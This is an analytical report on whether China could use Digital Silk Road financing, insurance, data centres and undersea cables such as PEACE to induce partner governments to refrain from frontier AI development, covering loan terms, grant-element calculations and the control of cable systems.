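# China's Digital Silk Road as an inducement for restraint on frontier AI

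## What the Digital Silk Road is and what it would mean to trade it for AI restraint

The Digital Silk Road (DSR) is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), China's programme, begun in 2013, of financing and building infrastructure in other countries. Chinese companies, often with help from Chinese ministries and state banks, build and run telephone networks, undersea cables, data centres and cloud services in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. The DSR began in 2015 as a plan for cables. Partner governments now also look to it for artificial intelligence (AI), so China might offer digital infrastructure to a government in return for its agreement not to pursue the most powerful kind of AI.

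*Countering the Digital Silk Road*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, reports that Kenya borrowed $200 million from the Export-Import Bank of China (China Exim Bank) for a package that included a national cloud facility (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025). Other governments want similar facilities. At a ministerial meeting in Xi'an in July 2026, a Guinean official hoped for Chinese partners in data centres, and a deputy minister from Laos described plans for an AI computing hub that would run on the country's hydropower (China Daily, 2026). In a trade for AI restraint, China would offer a government a data centre on easy terms, where ministries and firms could store records and run software, and the government would promise to stay out of frontier AI. The questions are whether China would ever make that offer and whether a government that accepted it would be giving anything up.

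### From cables to "small yet smart"

The founding text, *Vision and Actions on Jointly Building Silk Road Economic Belt* (2015), uses the name "Information Silk Road". China's economic planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued it with the ministries of foreign affairs and commerce. The plan is mostly about railways, ports, energy, trade and finance, and only one short paragraph covers the Information Silk Road. That paragraph calls for optical cables across borders, submarine cables between continents and better satellite links, but does not mention data centres or AI.

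The same document commits the BRI to non-interference in other states' internal affairs and gives enterprises "the primary role". Neither fits easily with placing conditions on a partner's AI policy. A country's AI policy is an internal affair, and a company that sells data centres has no obvious reason to care whether the buyer also trains large models.

In December 2017 China and six other countries launched an initiative on the digital economy at the World Internet Conference, which China hosts. According to the Belt and Road Portal's *Initiative on Belt and Road digital economy cooperation launched*, its aims were better broadband, more e-commerce, digital transformation and support for internet start-ups. An official progress report from the Office of the Leading Group for Promoting the Belt and Road Initiative (2019) lists seven partners: Egypt, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand,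 Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. By then China had also signed agreements on the Digital Silk Road itself with 16 countries.

That report came out in April 2019, in the week of the second Belt and Road Forum. Thibaut (2026) writes in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, a study for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, that Chinese officials presented the DSR at the forum as a programme in its own right. The results they could show by then were still mainly cables. Xinhua Silk Road's *China going all out to build digital Silk Road with BRI partners* (2019) cited the first overland fibre-optic link between China and Pakistan, which opened in July 2018.

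In 2021, President Xi Jinping signalled a preference for "small yet smart" projects, meaning commercially viable work in cloud computing, financial technology and AI rather than the railways and power stations of the BRI's first years. Deals have not been small since then. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite figures that put the average BRI or DSR deal at $672 million in 2024 and $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. But the kind of work did change. *Digital Silk Road* (2025), from the research institute of the state-owned operator China Telecom, describes a progression from 4G, 5G and fibre to the cloud computing and AI services that run on top of them.

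AI appeared in the official texts earlier than that. China's 2017 national AI plan linked AI to the BRI and the DSR and called for joint research centres, as Thibaut notes, and a BRI action plan on technical standards from December of that year listed AI among its priorities. In October 2023, at the third Belt and Road Forum, China and thirteen partners, including Argentina, Ethiopia, Kenya, Malaysia and Thailand, endorsed the *Beijing Initiative on the Belt and Road International Digital Economy Cooperation*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In it they promise to work on cloud data centres, and one of its twenty points is about AI. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 goes further and includes AI collaboration platforms and application centres under the BRI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*.

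### A fading label and a growing business

At least 146 countries have signed memoranda to join the BRI. Chilukuri and Scanlon count only 16 that have signed one for the DSR, with no new signings since 2020. Chinese sources put the number at 17. China Daily's *Digital cooperation seen as key to world's recovery* cites a government white paper that gives this figure for the end of 2022, and the China Telecom Research Institute still gave 17 in 2025. China had already reached 16 by March 2019, so on either count, countries have almost stopped signing DSR memoranda.

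The business itself has kept growing. By 2022 Chinese technology and telecommunications firms had investments or projects in at least 165 countries, including close American allies. By late 2023 China had science and technology agreements with more than 80 countries, nearly all of them not labelled as part of the DSR. Chilukuri and Scanlon also report that DSR investment grew by 794 per cent in 2022 and by another 905 per cent in 2023. Together those rates imply a ninetyfold rise in two years, which is possible only because investment in 2021 was so low. The underlying estimates are approximate, but the upward trend is clear enough.

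China let a successful brand lapse mostly because it had become a liability. From about 2019 the United States pressed other governments to keep Chinese equipment out of their networks, and American officials cited the DSR label as proof that the Chinese state backed the seller. A 2017 press release about Huawei's work on C-Lion1, a cable between Finland and Germany, advertised a "direct Digital Silk Road", wording that would have helped Huawei's competitors a few years later. Chinese provinces kept using the term after the central government became reluctant to. Thibaut cites a dataset with 21 central plans on the DSR between 2015 and 2019, and 42 provincial documents in 2021 alone.

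The two American studies disagree about what happened next. Chilukuri and Scanlon find the term less and less often in central policy documents after 2022, while Thibaut sees a revival since 2023. They probably differ because the first study counts documents and memoranda, while the second relies more on speeches, forums and diplomatic initiatives. The name is certainly still used at public events. About 800 people from more than 50 countries came to the Digital Silk Road forum in Xi'an in July 2026, where a Bangladeshi minister called the DSR "an economic lifeline", according to Xinhua's *Digital Silk Road forum in China eyes intelligence-driven cooperation* (2026). A condition about AI, if one exists, is therefore more likely to be in a loan contract, a cloud contract or a bilateral technology agreement that never mentions the DSR.

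A narrow definition of the Digital Silk Road (DSR) includes only projects that carry the label, which makes it depend on publicity decisions that can change from year to year. Tencent and Alibaba, for instance, presented investments they had already made in Southeast Asia as DSR projects to win political support. Chilukuri and Scanlon define the DSR more broadly, as the state-enabled spread of Chinese digital infrastructure and technology abroad. "State-enabled" covers domestic subsidies that let a firm charge less overseas, help with technical standards and training, diplomatic backing, and direct finance for particular projects.

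The rest of this report uses the broad definition, which includes many sales that would have gone ahead without Beijing's involvement. China can attach conditions only to what it can withhold, so the size of the broadly defined DSR is a poor guide to how much China has to bargain with.

### Who would make the offer

No single body runs the DSR. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets its direction with five ministries: the National Development and Reform Commission and the ministries of foreign affairs, commerce, industry and information technology, and science and technology. They publish plans and sign framework agreements with other governments.

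Policy banks, which are state banks that lend for government aims, help finance large or strategically important projects. China Exim Bank supports Chinese exports. The China Development Bank raises money for big infrastructure projects, most of them in China. Sinosure, a state insurer, covers lenders if a foreign borrower fails to pay.

Companies do nearly all the actual work:

- Huawei, which its employees own, is the world's largest supplier of telecommunications equipment. It has used its position in networks to sell data centres, cloud services and city surveillance systems.
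- ZTE, in which state enterprises hold a controlling stake, also sells network equipment. In Venezuela it helped the government build a national identity database.
- Alibaba rents out computing from data centres in Asia and elsewhere, and develops its own AI models.
- HMN Tech, a private firm that used to belong to Huawei, builds undersea cables.

How far the state can direct these firms is disputed. It holds "golden shares", often of about 1 per cent, in units of Alibaba and Tencent, which carry special rights over important decisions. But Chilukuri and Scanlon conclude that Beijing has less control over what companies do abroad than outsiders tend to assume, and Thibaut describes Chinese firms competing with one another in the same foreign markets.

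This division of labour is awkward for a bargain over AI. A ministry could negotiate the promise and a policy bank could write it into a loan, but a company would have to deliver the goods, and its interests may conflict with the bargain. In 2025, for example, Huawei was trying to sell its AI chips to customers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Malaysia, and a chip seller does not usually ask its customers to limit their AI plans.

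### What a government would be giving up

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly while processing enormous quantities of text and other data. Anyone with access can then run the model to translate a document or write a program. Training and running a model both need compute, the processing capacity supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Training one of the world's leading models needs far more of it than running a model does, and takes a vast number of chips working together. To run models on its own premises, a ministry can buy a self-contained unit from Huawei with chips, models and software already installed.

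Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the very large training runs that produce them. Restraint is a state's commitment not to develop frontier AI or let others develop it on its territory. This is much narrower than a promise to do without AI. Laos, for example, could keep developing LaoAI, a model for the Lao language and culture, under any sensible version of the pledge. Lao ministries and businesses could also use the planned hydropower hub to run finished models, but Laos would break the pledge if a foreign company rented the hub to train the next leading model.

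For most DSR partners, a promise not to host matters more than a promise not to train. They are nowhere near training a frontier model, so promising not to would require no sacrifice from them and bring China no benefit. But some of them do have land and electricity. *Belt and Road cooperation takes on new flair* (Liu and Shu, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a Kazakh vice minister cited both, along with "flexible legislation", when he said his country hoped to work with DeepSeek, Huawei and Alibaba. A country like Kazakhstan would lose real business if it agreed not to host.

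American firms dominate the AI frontier, so a pledge to host no frontier training would mainly keep out American companies. If the pledge quietly exempted Chinese companies, it would reserve a market for them. To count as restraint, it has to apply no matter who owns the model.

### Inducement, aid, sale and leverage

An inducement is a benefit that one party offers on condition that the other does, or refrains from doing, something specific. In the example, China finances the data centre only if the government stays out of frontier AI. The government knows the condition before it signs and can refuse. China has to be willing to withhold the financing if it does.

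China could also give the same building as aid in the hope of goodwill, and the government would owe nothing in particular. Or Huawei could sell it, and the government's obligation would end once it had paid. Real projects often mix aid and sales. A policy bank's loan may be cheap enough to count partly as aid while requiring the borrower to buy Chinese equipment. That condition restricts how the borrower spends the money, but not what it does in other fields.

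Leverage works differently again, because the demand comes later. Suppose a government buys a Chinese data centre with no conditions attached. Its ministries move their records there, its staff learn the Chinese software, and Chinese engineers keep the machines running. Five years later, China asks for a favour, and the government agrees because moving everything elsewhere would cost too much. China may well have got what it wanted, but this wasn't a trade, because it offered nothing in return for the favour while the government still had a free choice.

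Inducements are also easy to overvalue. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that Huawei and ZTE have at times bid at least 30 per cent below their Western competitors. At a 30 per cent discount, a data centre that would cost $100 million from a Western supplier would cost $70 million from a Chinese one. If the two are otherwise equal, China is offering the government $30 million for its promise, because the government could have bought the Western one anyway. If Huawei would charge any customer $70 million, with or without a promise, the inducement is worth nothing.

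### Two readings

On one reading, China could use the DSR to reward restraint by making the supply of what partner governments want depend on their staying out of frontier AI. If China were already doing this, there should be a clause to that effect in its agreements, or at least a pattern in which governments that turn away frontier projects get better terms than governments that court them.

On the other reading, the DSR is chiefly a source of dependence. Digital systems are built in layers, together called a technology stack, which run from networks and data centres up through chips and cloud software to models and applications. A government that has taken one layer from a Chinese supplier has reason to take the next from the same place so that the parts work together, and Thibaut argues that each such step makes it harder to leave. This reading predicts bundled sales and growing Chinese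 influence, but not that China would want to keep its partners away from advanced AI.

The public record so far favours dependence. The Beijing Initiative is "voluntary and non-binding", encourages the growth of AI industries and allows each country to chart its own path. It calls for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", but no clause limits frontier development. This is only modest evidence, since a ceremonial declaration with thirteen partners is very unlikely to contain a hard bargain.

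The two readings are compatible. China could use dependence built up for commercial reasons to demand restraint later. Restraint could also come about without any demand, since a government that can rent a good Chinese model through a Chinese cloud may never bother to attract a frontier project of its own. That government would be abstaining without having promised anything, and it could stop as soon as it got a better offer.

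## How Chinese loans, insurance and company money pay for digital projects

A government that wants a data centre but lacks the cash can borrow from a Chinese state bank, buy on credit from the supplier, or let a Chinese company build it at its own expense and charge for the service. The source of the money matters for any bargain over AI because a state bank can refuse a loan on political grounds, while a company spending its own money wants to close the sale.

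### From request to repayment

The idea for a data centre may well come from a firm that hopes to build it. In *China's infrastructure finance in Africa*, a working paper for the London think tank ODI Global, Foster, Islam and colleagues (2026) find that Chinese state enterprises have actively helped to identify projects and arrange finance for them, particularly in telecommunications. Arnold, in *Development aid and fiber-optic network providers*, describes a common package called "EPC+F" (engineering, procurement, construction and finance), in which a contractor such as Huawei or ZTE designs the system, buys the equipment and installs it, and a Chinese bank provides the money. The package appeals most to governments that ordinary lenders turn away.

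The construction contract can come years before the loan. *A New State of Lending*, a 2023 Boston University study by Moses, Hwang and colleagues, traces an airport project in Benin. The government signed a $762 million contract with a Chinese state company in 2016, under a new law that critics said sidestepped competitive tenders. China Exim Bank inspected the site in 2019 and signed a $671 million loan in May 2021.

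For the cheapest loans, the two governments first sign a framework agreement that names the project, and then the bank and the borrower's finance ministry sign the loan. According to Urgewald, a German environmental group, export buyer's credits (loans to foreign customers for buying Chinese goods) require no agreement between governments, run for at most 15 years and cover up to 85 per cent of the cost. For a $200 million data centre, the borrowing government would have to find at least $30 million itself.

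Foster and colleagues set out the usual terms. "Grace" means the opening years of a loan, when the borrower pays interest but no principal.

| Source of money | Currency | Interest rate | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Exim Bank, concessional loan | Renminbi | 2–3 per cent | 15–20 years, 5 years' grace |
| China Exim Bank, export buyer's credit | US dollars | Varies | 15 years, 3–5 years' grace |
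| China Development Bank, commercial loan | US dollars or euros | Floating market rate | Varies, 3–5 years' grace |
| State-owned commercial bank | US dollars or euros | Floating market rate | Varies |
| Credit from the supplier, such as Huawei or ZTE | US dollars | Varies | Varies |

Banks that lend to risky governments on commercial terms often want insurance, which Sinosure sells. Its policies cover up to 90 or 95 per cent of a project's value against default and political upheaval, for as long as 15 years. Moses and colleagues report that officials in Senegal had to settle Sinosure cover, among other items, before a $465 million water project could go ahead. In Ghana, Sinosure insured an $85 million credit from a Chinese shipbuilding company for the expansion of a military hospital. If a government stops paying, Sinosure compensates the lender, but the government still owes the money.

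Once the loan is in force, the bank usually pays the contractor directly as the work advances, so much of the money never leaves China. The bank can also suspend payments, as China Exim Bank did in Ethiopia because it was worried about the country's debts. Some loans are signed but never reach this stage. Zambia signed a $333 million loan in 2017 for the second phase of its digital government programme, but the deal fell through in 2022.

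The treasury must then repay the loan. Suppose a government borrows $200 million at 2 per cent over 20 years, with seven years' grace. The amount matches Chilukuri and Scanlon's figure for Kenya's loan, but the terms are illustrative. For the first seven years the government pays only interest, at $4 million a year. In the eighth year it starts to repay the principal in 13 equal annual instalments of $15.4 million, and that year's bill rises to $19.4 million. By then many of the original servers will need replacing. A data centre that mostly holds ministries' records earns little, so taxpayers cover most of the bill.

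### What lenders already demand

Chinese state loans already carry conditions. Most are tied loans, meaning that the borrower must spend some or all of the money on goods and services from China. China Exim Bank usually requires Chinese vendors to supply at least half of the goods that a loan pays for. Chilukuri and Scanlon take this rule from a 2013 RAND Corporation study, so it is better evidence of long-standing practice than of the terms of a contract signed this year. In a Huawei data centre, the Chinese share is likely to be well above half anyway, because Huawei makes the servers, the network equipment and much of the software.

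Lenders also want security. AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot*, a 2023 study from a research lab at the American university William & Mary, finds that 72 per cent of Chinese lending to low- and middle-income countries is now backed by collateral, up from 19 per cent at the turn of the century. The collateral is often cash in an escrow account, from which a policy bank can take overdue payments without asking the borrower. The highest penalty rate for late payment rose from 3 per cent in 2014–2017 to 8.7 per cent in 2018–2021. Data centres make poor collateral because they earn little foreign currency and lose value quickly, so governments have instead pledged cash or exports such as oil, iron ore and cocoa.

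Much of this is secret. AidData reports that escrow and rescheduling agreements often contain broader confidentiality clauses than the original loan, and that banks have made most of their withdrawals without national auditors or parliaments seeing them. A clause about AI in such a contract could stay hidden from outsiders for years. Researchers have obtained a fair number of contracts, but AidData's collection only covers loans up to 2021, when few governments were thinking about frontier AI, so it is unlikely to contain an AI clause.

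A more telling precedent is the clause that links one project to another. Devex's *How does China lend*, which reports on a study of 100 loan contracts, gives an example from Argentina. The China Development Bank lent $2 billion for a railway, and a "cross-cancellation" clause made that loan depend on a separate hydroelectric scheme, for which Chinese banks had lent $4.7 billion. If Argentina abandoned the dams, it would put the railway's funding at risk. A similar clause could tie funding for a data centre to a promise about AI training. But the Argentine clause protected the banks' own business, and someone in government would have to order them to add one about frontier AI.

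### What a cheap loan is worth

The standard measure of how far a loan beats ordinary borrowing is the grant element, the share of the loan that amounts to a gift:

GE = (1 − r/d)(1 − A)

Here r is the interest rate on the loan, and d is the discount rate, which represents the cost of comparable borrowing. A is the average discount factor on the principal payments, meaning the value today of a dollar of principal repaid later, averaged over all the instalments.

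If the bank charged the full rate, d, the future payments would be worth exactly one dollar today for each dollar lent, and there would be no gift. Principal payments account for A of that dollar, and interest payments account for the remaining 1 − A. Charging a lower rate, r, cuts the interest payments by the fraction 1 − r/d, so the gift per dollar lent is (1 − r/d) × (1 − A).

In the example, r is 2 per cent and d is set at 5 per cent, so the cut in interest is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. At that discount rate, a dollar that the government repays in year 8 is worth 68 cents today, and one repaid in year 20 is worth 38 cents. The average over the 13 instalments, A, is 0.514. The grant element is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 0.514), or about 29 per cent. On a $200 million loan, that is equivalent to a gift of about $58 million.

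The loan terms in the example are slightly generous. With the five-year grace period that Foster and colleagues list as usual, and everything else unchanged, the gift is $55 million. At the less generous end of their range, 3 per cent over 15 years, it is $32 million.

The discount rate matters even more. A government that would have to pay 9 per cent elsewhere gains $107 million from the loan in the example. If the bank can raise money at 3 per cent, the same loan costs China about $22 million. Cheap credit is attractive as an inducement because the borrower gains far more than the lender gives up. But the $22 million leaves out the risk of default. Other lenders charge 9 per cent because they fear they won't be repaid, and a Chinese bank that lends at 2 per cent takes on the same risk.

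Tied purchases can reduce or wipe out the gift. If the whole $200 million goes to a contractor who charges 20 per cent more than a competitive bidder would, the government gets a data centre worth $167 million. The overpayment of $33 million leaves only $25 million of the gift, and a mark-up of 41 per cent would leave nothing. If only half the spending is tied, and the government buys the rest at competitive prices, the 20 per cent mark-up costs about $17 million and leaves $42 million.

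Evidence on whether mark-ups of that size are realistic is patchy. Arnold cites construction projects in Uganda and Zambia as signs that the contractor-led package can cost more than conventional Western funding. Chilukuri and Scanlon report a Kenyan lawyer's public allegation that Chinese firms routinely pay kickbacks of 10 to 30 per cent of a contract's value. On a $200 million contract that would be $20 million to $60 million, so officials could end up with the entire gift meant for the country. However, the bids by Huawei and ZTE were at least 30 per cent below those of their Western rivals, and prices that low may leave the gift intact. But low bids are to be expected when rivals are also bidding, and a government whose lender insists on a Chinese contractor has given up much of that protection.

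### How much of the money is the state's

The fullest count of state lending for digital equipment covers Huawei. It includes 99 of the company's projects around the world, which Chinese banks supported with loans totalling $14.8 billion between 1997 and 2019, or about $150 million per project. China Exim Bank made 56 of the loans and the China Development Bank made 25. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite The Wall Street Journal's *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise* for these numbers. That article also gives a broader total of about $16 billion since 1998, which includes finance for Huawei itself, and reports more than $30 billion in credit lines for Huawei's customers. A credit line is the maximum a customer can borrow, and outsiders do not know how much customers used. Researchers quoted in Good Authority's *How Huawei could survive Trump* tried to trace how Huawei had spent $30 billion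 in credit lines from the China Development Bank but could not.

Much of this lending came before the DSR. Tugendhat and Voo (2021), in *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance*, collected data on Chinese technology loans to Africa from 2000 to 2018 and found that the largest amounts were lent before 2015. Ethiopia alone borrowed just over $3.5 billion for telecommunications, roughly $2.7 billion of it for work by ZTE. Tugendhat and Voo suspect that the DSR was partly a new name for existing business.

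Chilukuri and Scanlon cite an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that only about 10 per cent of DSR projects received direct state-backed loans between 2015 and 2022. These loans may well make up a larger share of the money, since policy banks prefer large projects. The estimate also leaves out projects that the state supported only through insurance or domestic subsidies.

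Meanwhile, policy banks were reducing all types of foreign lending. Foster and colleagues say this was because China tightened its financial rules after losing foreign reserves in 2015, and because the commodity boom that had supported African borrowers ended in 2014. According to Chilukuri and Scanlon, the two policy banks cut their BRI and DSR lending by 86 per cent between 2016 and 2024.

The decline is clearest in Africa. Chinese loans to the continent exceeded $10 billion in every year from 2012 to 2018, peaking at $28.8 billion in 2016, according to Zawya's *China's Africa lending nearly halved in 2024, shifts to yuan*. *China pulls back on funding African projects* (Onukwue, 2026) reports that they came to $2.1 billion in 2024, the latest annual figure in Boston University's loan database, updated in January 2026. That figure covers all sectors, from roads to hospitals, and counts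 the amount lenders promised, which may exceed what they paid out. Repayments now exceed new funding. The news site Semafor cites an analysis in which Africa received a net $30 billion from China between 2010 and 2014 and paid out a net $22 billion over the most recent five years.

Commercial banks have made up only a small part of the share of China's overseas lending that its policy banks have lost. Their share rose from an average of 15 per cent before the BRI to 22 per cent in 2018–2021, while the policy banks' share fell from about three-quarters to 22 per cent. Chilukuri and Scanlon deny that Chinese lending has collapsed and argue that commercial banks covered the policy banks' retreat. Their evidence is that the People's Bank of China and its subsidiaries made 54 per cent of China's overseas loans in 2021, but the People's Bank is the country's central bank. The figure comes from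 an AidData study. According to a report on the study by VOA, the American broadcaster, the central bank and the agency that manages China's currency reserves made more than half of that year's loans, and almost all of them were bailouts. AidData's own breakdown is consistent with this, with 58 per cent of lending in 2021 going to emergency rescues and 31 per cent to infrastructure. Rescue loans help governments keep up payments on old debts rather than build data centres.

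Chilukuri and Scanlon also write that after the Belt and Road Forum of October 2023, Xi told the two policy banks to set up a $48 billion "financing window" for the next phase of the BRI. In the next sentence they put the new financing at nearly $100 billion. The two figures agree only if each bank was to open its own $48 billion window. Chilukuri and Scanlon expect the policy banks to play a larger part in digital projects as a result. That is possible, but the windows are for the BRI as a whole and are only promises to lend. In Africa, at least, lending fell by nearly half in the year after the announcement.

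Company money has grown in the meantime. *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1* (Nedopil, 2026) puts Chinese investment in BRI countries at $49.8 billion in the first half of 2026 and construction contracts at $76.5 billion, together a record for a first half. In all of 2025, investment was $85.2 billion and construction contracts were $128.4 billion. Private companies' share of this business rose from 12.5 per cent in 2020 to 47.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, and these companies often pay from their own balance sheets.

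These totals include more than Chinese spending on the DSR. In Nedopil's data, the technology sector reached $17 billion in the first half of 2026, but the sector includes grid batteries, a battery factory in Indonesia and a green ammonia scheme in Ethiopia. The high growth rates for DSR investment in 2022 and 2023 that Chilukuri and Scanlon quote come from an earlier report in the same series, so they may also partly measure batteries. The money behind construction contracts need not be Chinese either. In Egypt, for example, Chinese contractors are building battery projects with up to $223.5 million in loans from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Nedopil also includes investments that companies have announced but may never make. China's commerce ministry put actual direct investment in BRI partners at only $14.66 billion for January to May 2026, although it does not explain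 which countries it counts.

No source gives a reliable total for what Chinese companies spend abroad on networks, data centres and cloud services, but policy banks lend much less than they did in 2016 and private firms invest much more.

### What the state could withhold

China can most easily attach a condition to a project that needs a policy bank's money. About one DSR project in ten does, according to the only available estimate. An unknown number of others depend on Sinosure, which could refuse to insure a loan to a government that tries to attract frontier AI projects. But refusing insurance would be a clumsy way to apply pressure, because insurance matters most to lenders who doubt that a borrower will repay, and a refusal would also hurt the Chinese contractor.

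The sums are also small. Boston University's database lists three Chinese loans to Africa for information and communications technology in 2021 and 2022, all from China Exim Bank: $148 million for a data centre in Senegal, $80 million for surveillance in Angola and $39 million for broadband in Benin. If all three had the terms of the example above, they would contain a gift of about $78 million before any mark-up. A company that needs a site to train a frontier model could easily offer more than that.

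Syndicated loans, in which several banks lend together, are even harder to use. AidData finds that they make up half of China's non-emergency lending to low- and middle-income countries, and that more than 80 per cent of these loans include Western commercial banks or multilateral institutions. Those lenders would also have to accept a clause on AI restraint, and they seem to have little reason to, especially if the clause kept American companies out of the borrower's market.

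When a company funds a project itself, the Chinese state would have to act through that company. It could tell Alibaba not to build a data centre in a country that hosts frontier training, and its golden shares might help it enforce the instruction. But Alibaba would lose the sale, and the partner government could turn to another supplier. A subsidy that Huawei receives at home lowers its prices everywhere, so China cannot easily deny the benefit to one customer over that customer's AI policy.

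Chinese state money is also scarcest where restraint would matter most. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that Chinese firms are putting most of their new cloud and AI investment into the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where demand is strong enough to make projects profitable. Rich Gulf states have the money and energy to host frontier training and don't need a cheap loan from China Exim Bank. Most governments that need such loans are too poor, or too short of electricity, to attract a frontier project. Laos, which has hydropower and plans for a computing hub, is one of the few countries that might both need a loan and be able to attract a frontier project.

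Even there, the bank's leverage would weaken as it paid out the money. Before signing, it can refuse the whole $200 million. Halfway through construction, it can stop paying, as it did in Ethiopia. Once it has paid the contractor, it has nothing more to withhold on that project, and the government has a working data centre and up to two decades to repay the loan. If the government then invited a frontier developer in, the bank could demand early repayment only if the contract allowed it, and the government might not have the money.

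## Undersea cables and telecom networks: what they provide and who controls them

The operator of an undersea cable or mobile network can interrupt service at any time while it is in use, whereas a bank's leverage over a borrower weakens as it pays out the loan. Several companies and governments share the power to interrupt an undersea cable, and the company that built it often has less of that power than the owner or the countries where the cable lands.

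### How a cable system works

Undersea cables carry about 98 per cent of international data traffic, according to *Seabed Lines of Communication*, a Cambridge study of cables in the Indo-Pacific. Each cable has pairs of glass fibres at its core, one fibre for each direction, and lasers on shore send data through them as pulses of light. With its protective layers, the cable is about as thick as a garden hose. Light fades with distance, so long cables have repeaters every 80 to 100 kilometres to boost the signal. The cable also carries electricity to power the repeaters, so an anchor that damages the insulation can disable the cable even if no fibre breaks.

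The cable comes ashore at a landing station. Terminal equipment there or in a nearby data centre connects it to the country's networks. Staff at a network operations centre, which may be in another country, monitor and control the whole system.

For decades most cables belonged to groups of telecom companies that shared the cost. American technology companies now finance many cables themselves, and Chilukuri and Scanlon report that these companies own or lease almost half of all undersea bandwidth. The owners hire a builder to supply the equipment and lay the cable. In each country a local operator, called the landing party, brings the cable ashore and connects it. When a cable breaks, the owners call in a repair ship, often through a regional scheme they pay into. About 200 faults occur worldwide each year, more than 80 per cent of them caused by anchors, fishing and other human activity,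 according to the *Report on China's Participation in the Construction and Protection of International Communication* (2025) from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

| Party | What it can do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Choose the route and builder, refuse to sell capacity, switch off the system | Needs permission to land, and customers may have other cables |
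| Builder | Design the equipment and perhaps hide a device in it | Hands control to the owner on completion, and cannot read well-encrypted data |
| Landing party | Inspect equipment and disconnect customers at its own station | Has little say over landings elsewhere |
| Landing state | Refuse a licence, restrict equipment, order interception or disconnection | Has no authority over stations abroad |
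| Coastal state on the route | Delay permits for surveys, laying and repairs | Has no general right to ban cables beyond its territorial sea |
| Repair company | Arrive late or serve another customer first | Owners can hire a different ship if one is free |

Coastal states do not always respect the limit on their power. *Finding a Balance in the Exclusive Economic Zone* (2025), a book on the law of the sea, notes that several demand prior approval for laying and repairing cables, a claim it regards as excessive. Chilukuri and Scanlon warn that China could use its territorial claims to delay permits for cables on important routes.

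### Reading the traffic and cutting it off

American objections to Chinese builders are mostly about espionage. In theory, a builder could hide a device in the equipment to copy the signal. Senders usually encrypt the content of their data but not the addresses that route it, so the copy would mostly show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much. An intelligence service would still find that useful, and it could store the encrypted content in case decryption becomes easier. For now, Chilukuri and Scanlon consider decryption difficult, perhaps prohibitively so. They also expect operators to notice quickly if anyone tampers with the cable itself, and think spying is likelier at landing points.

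The best-documented mass interception is by the US National Security Agency. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, showed the agency collecting data from fibre-optic cables around the world, sometimes with the help of telecom companies. An agency that has a cable operator's cooperation does not need the builder's help to intercept data. CAICT states that Chinese builders hand over the equipment and management systems when they finish a cable, and do not access the data. CAICT is an interested party, but its claim fits the industry's usual division of labour.

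Encryption does not prevent anyone from cutting off traffic. A cable's owner can switch off the terminal equipment, and a state where the cable lands can order a local operator to do so. Pearce (2026), in *UK to introduce new laws to protect subsea cable systems*, reports that British ministers are seeking the power to make telecom companies shut off connectivity. If China had similar authority over a Chinese-owned cable's control centre, it could cut off a customer in Africa without the local government's help.

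China also plays a significant part in cable repair, but mostly in its own region. S. B. Submarine Systems, which began as a Chinese-British joint venture, is one of three companies that maintain cables in the north-west Pacific under a scheme shared by operators from 19 countries and regions. CAICT credits it with more than 200 emergency repairs there. A slow repair by its ship could hurt Japan or Taiwan but would not affect Kenya or Pakistan, whose cables run through other waters.

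### PEACE, a cable under Chinese control

The PEACE cable (Pakistan & East Africa Connecting Europe) is the clearest case of a Chinese system on the DSR's routes. The section linking Pakistan, Kenya, Egypt and France entered service in 2022. In September 2024 its builder, HMN Tech (2024), announced that a 6,400-kilometre segment to Singapore was complete, bringing the total to more than 22,000 kilometres. TeleGeography's *PEACE Cable* now gives a length of 25,000 kilometres and lists landing points in 13 countries, none of them China. One landing point, in the United Arab Emirates, is due to open in 2026.

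The PEACE cable system can carry up to 192 terabits (trillion bits) per second on the best-equipped parts of its route. Capacity Media's *PEACE cable completes construction of Pakistan Egypt segment* gives 96 terabits per second for the stretch between Pakistan and Egypt, the equivalent of six full fibre pairs at 16 terabits each.

AidData's *China CITIC Bank Corporation Limited provides RMB 640.1 million loan*, an entry in its loan database, shows that three Chinese state-owned commercial banks lent 2.73 billion renminbi (about $450 million at AidData's exchange rate), or 96 per cent of the project's cost. China Construction Bank lent the most, 1.75 billion renminbi. The borrower was PEACE Cable International Network, a Hong Kong company owned by the Chinese cable maker Hengtong. Kenya and Pakistan therefore owe nothing on these loans, so China cannot use the debt to put pressure on them.

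Hengtong also holds the main stake in the cable's builder, HMN Tech. Huawei founded the company as Huawei Marine Networks. Under American pressure, it sold a majority stake to Hengtong in late 2019, according to Nikkei's *China's subsea cable drive defies U.S. sanctions*. CAICT's assurance that builders hand over control is less reassuring here because HMN Tech was handing PEACE to another company in the same group. The sale also did not completely separate HMN Tech from Huawei. When the cable reached Kenya in 2022, TechCentral, a South African news site, reported that Huawei was a shareholder in Hengtong's listed cable company.

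Telecom companies in Cyprus, Malta, Tunisia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates own the branches that connect their countries to PEACE's main line. The French operator Orange is the landing party in Marseille, and APNIC's *New submarine cable to strengthen Pakistan ICT community* (2020) identifies the internet provider Cybernet as its counterpart in Pakistan. A Hong Kong company, PCCW Global (2019), was responsible for selling capacity. The cable's "open cable" design lets customers replace the Chinese terminal equipment at their end with equipment from other manufacturers, but they cannot replace the repeaters on the seabed.

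If China asked Hengtong to cut Kenya off from the PEACE cable unless Kenya turned away a frontier AI project, Hengtong could probably do it. But PEACE was the sixth undersea cable to reach Kenya, so the country could move traffic to the others as far as their spare capacity allowed. Customers in the other countries where PEACE lands would also learn that their connection depended on Chinese foreign policy, and some would look for another cable.

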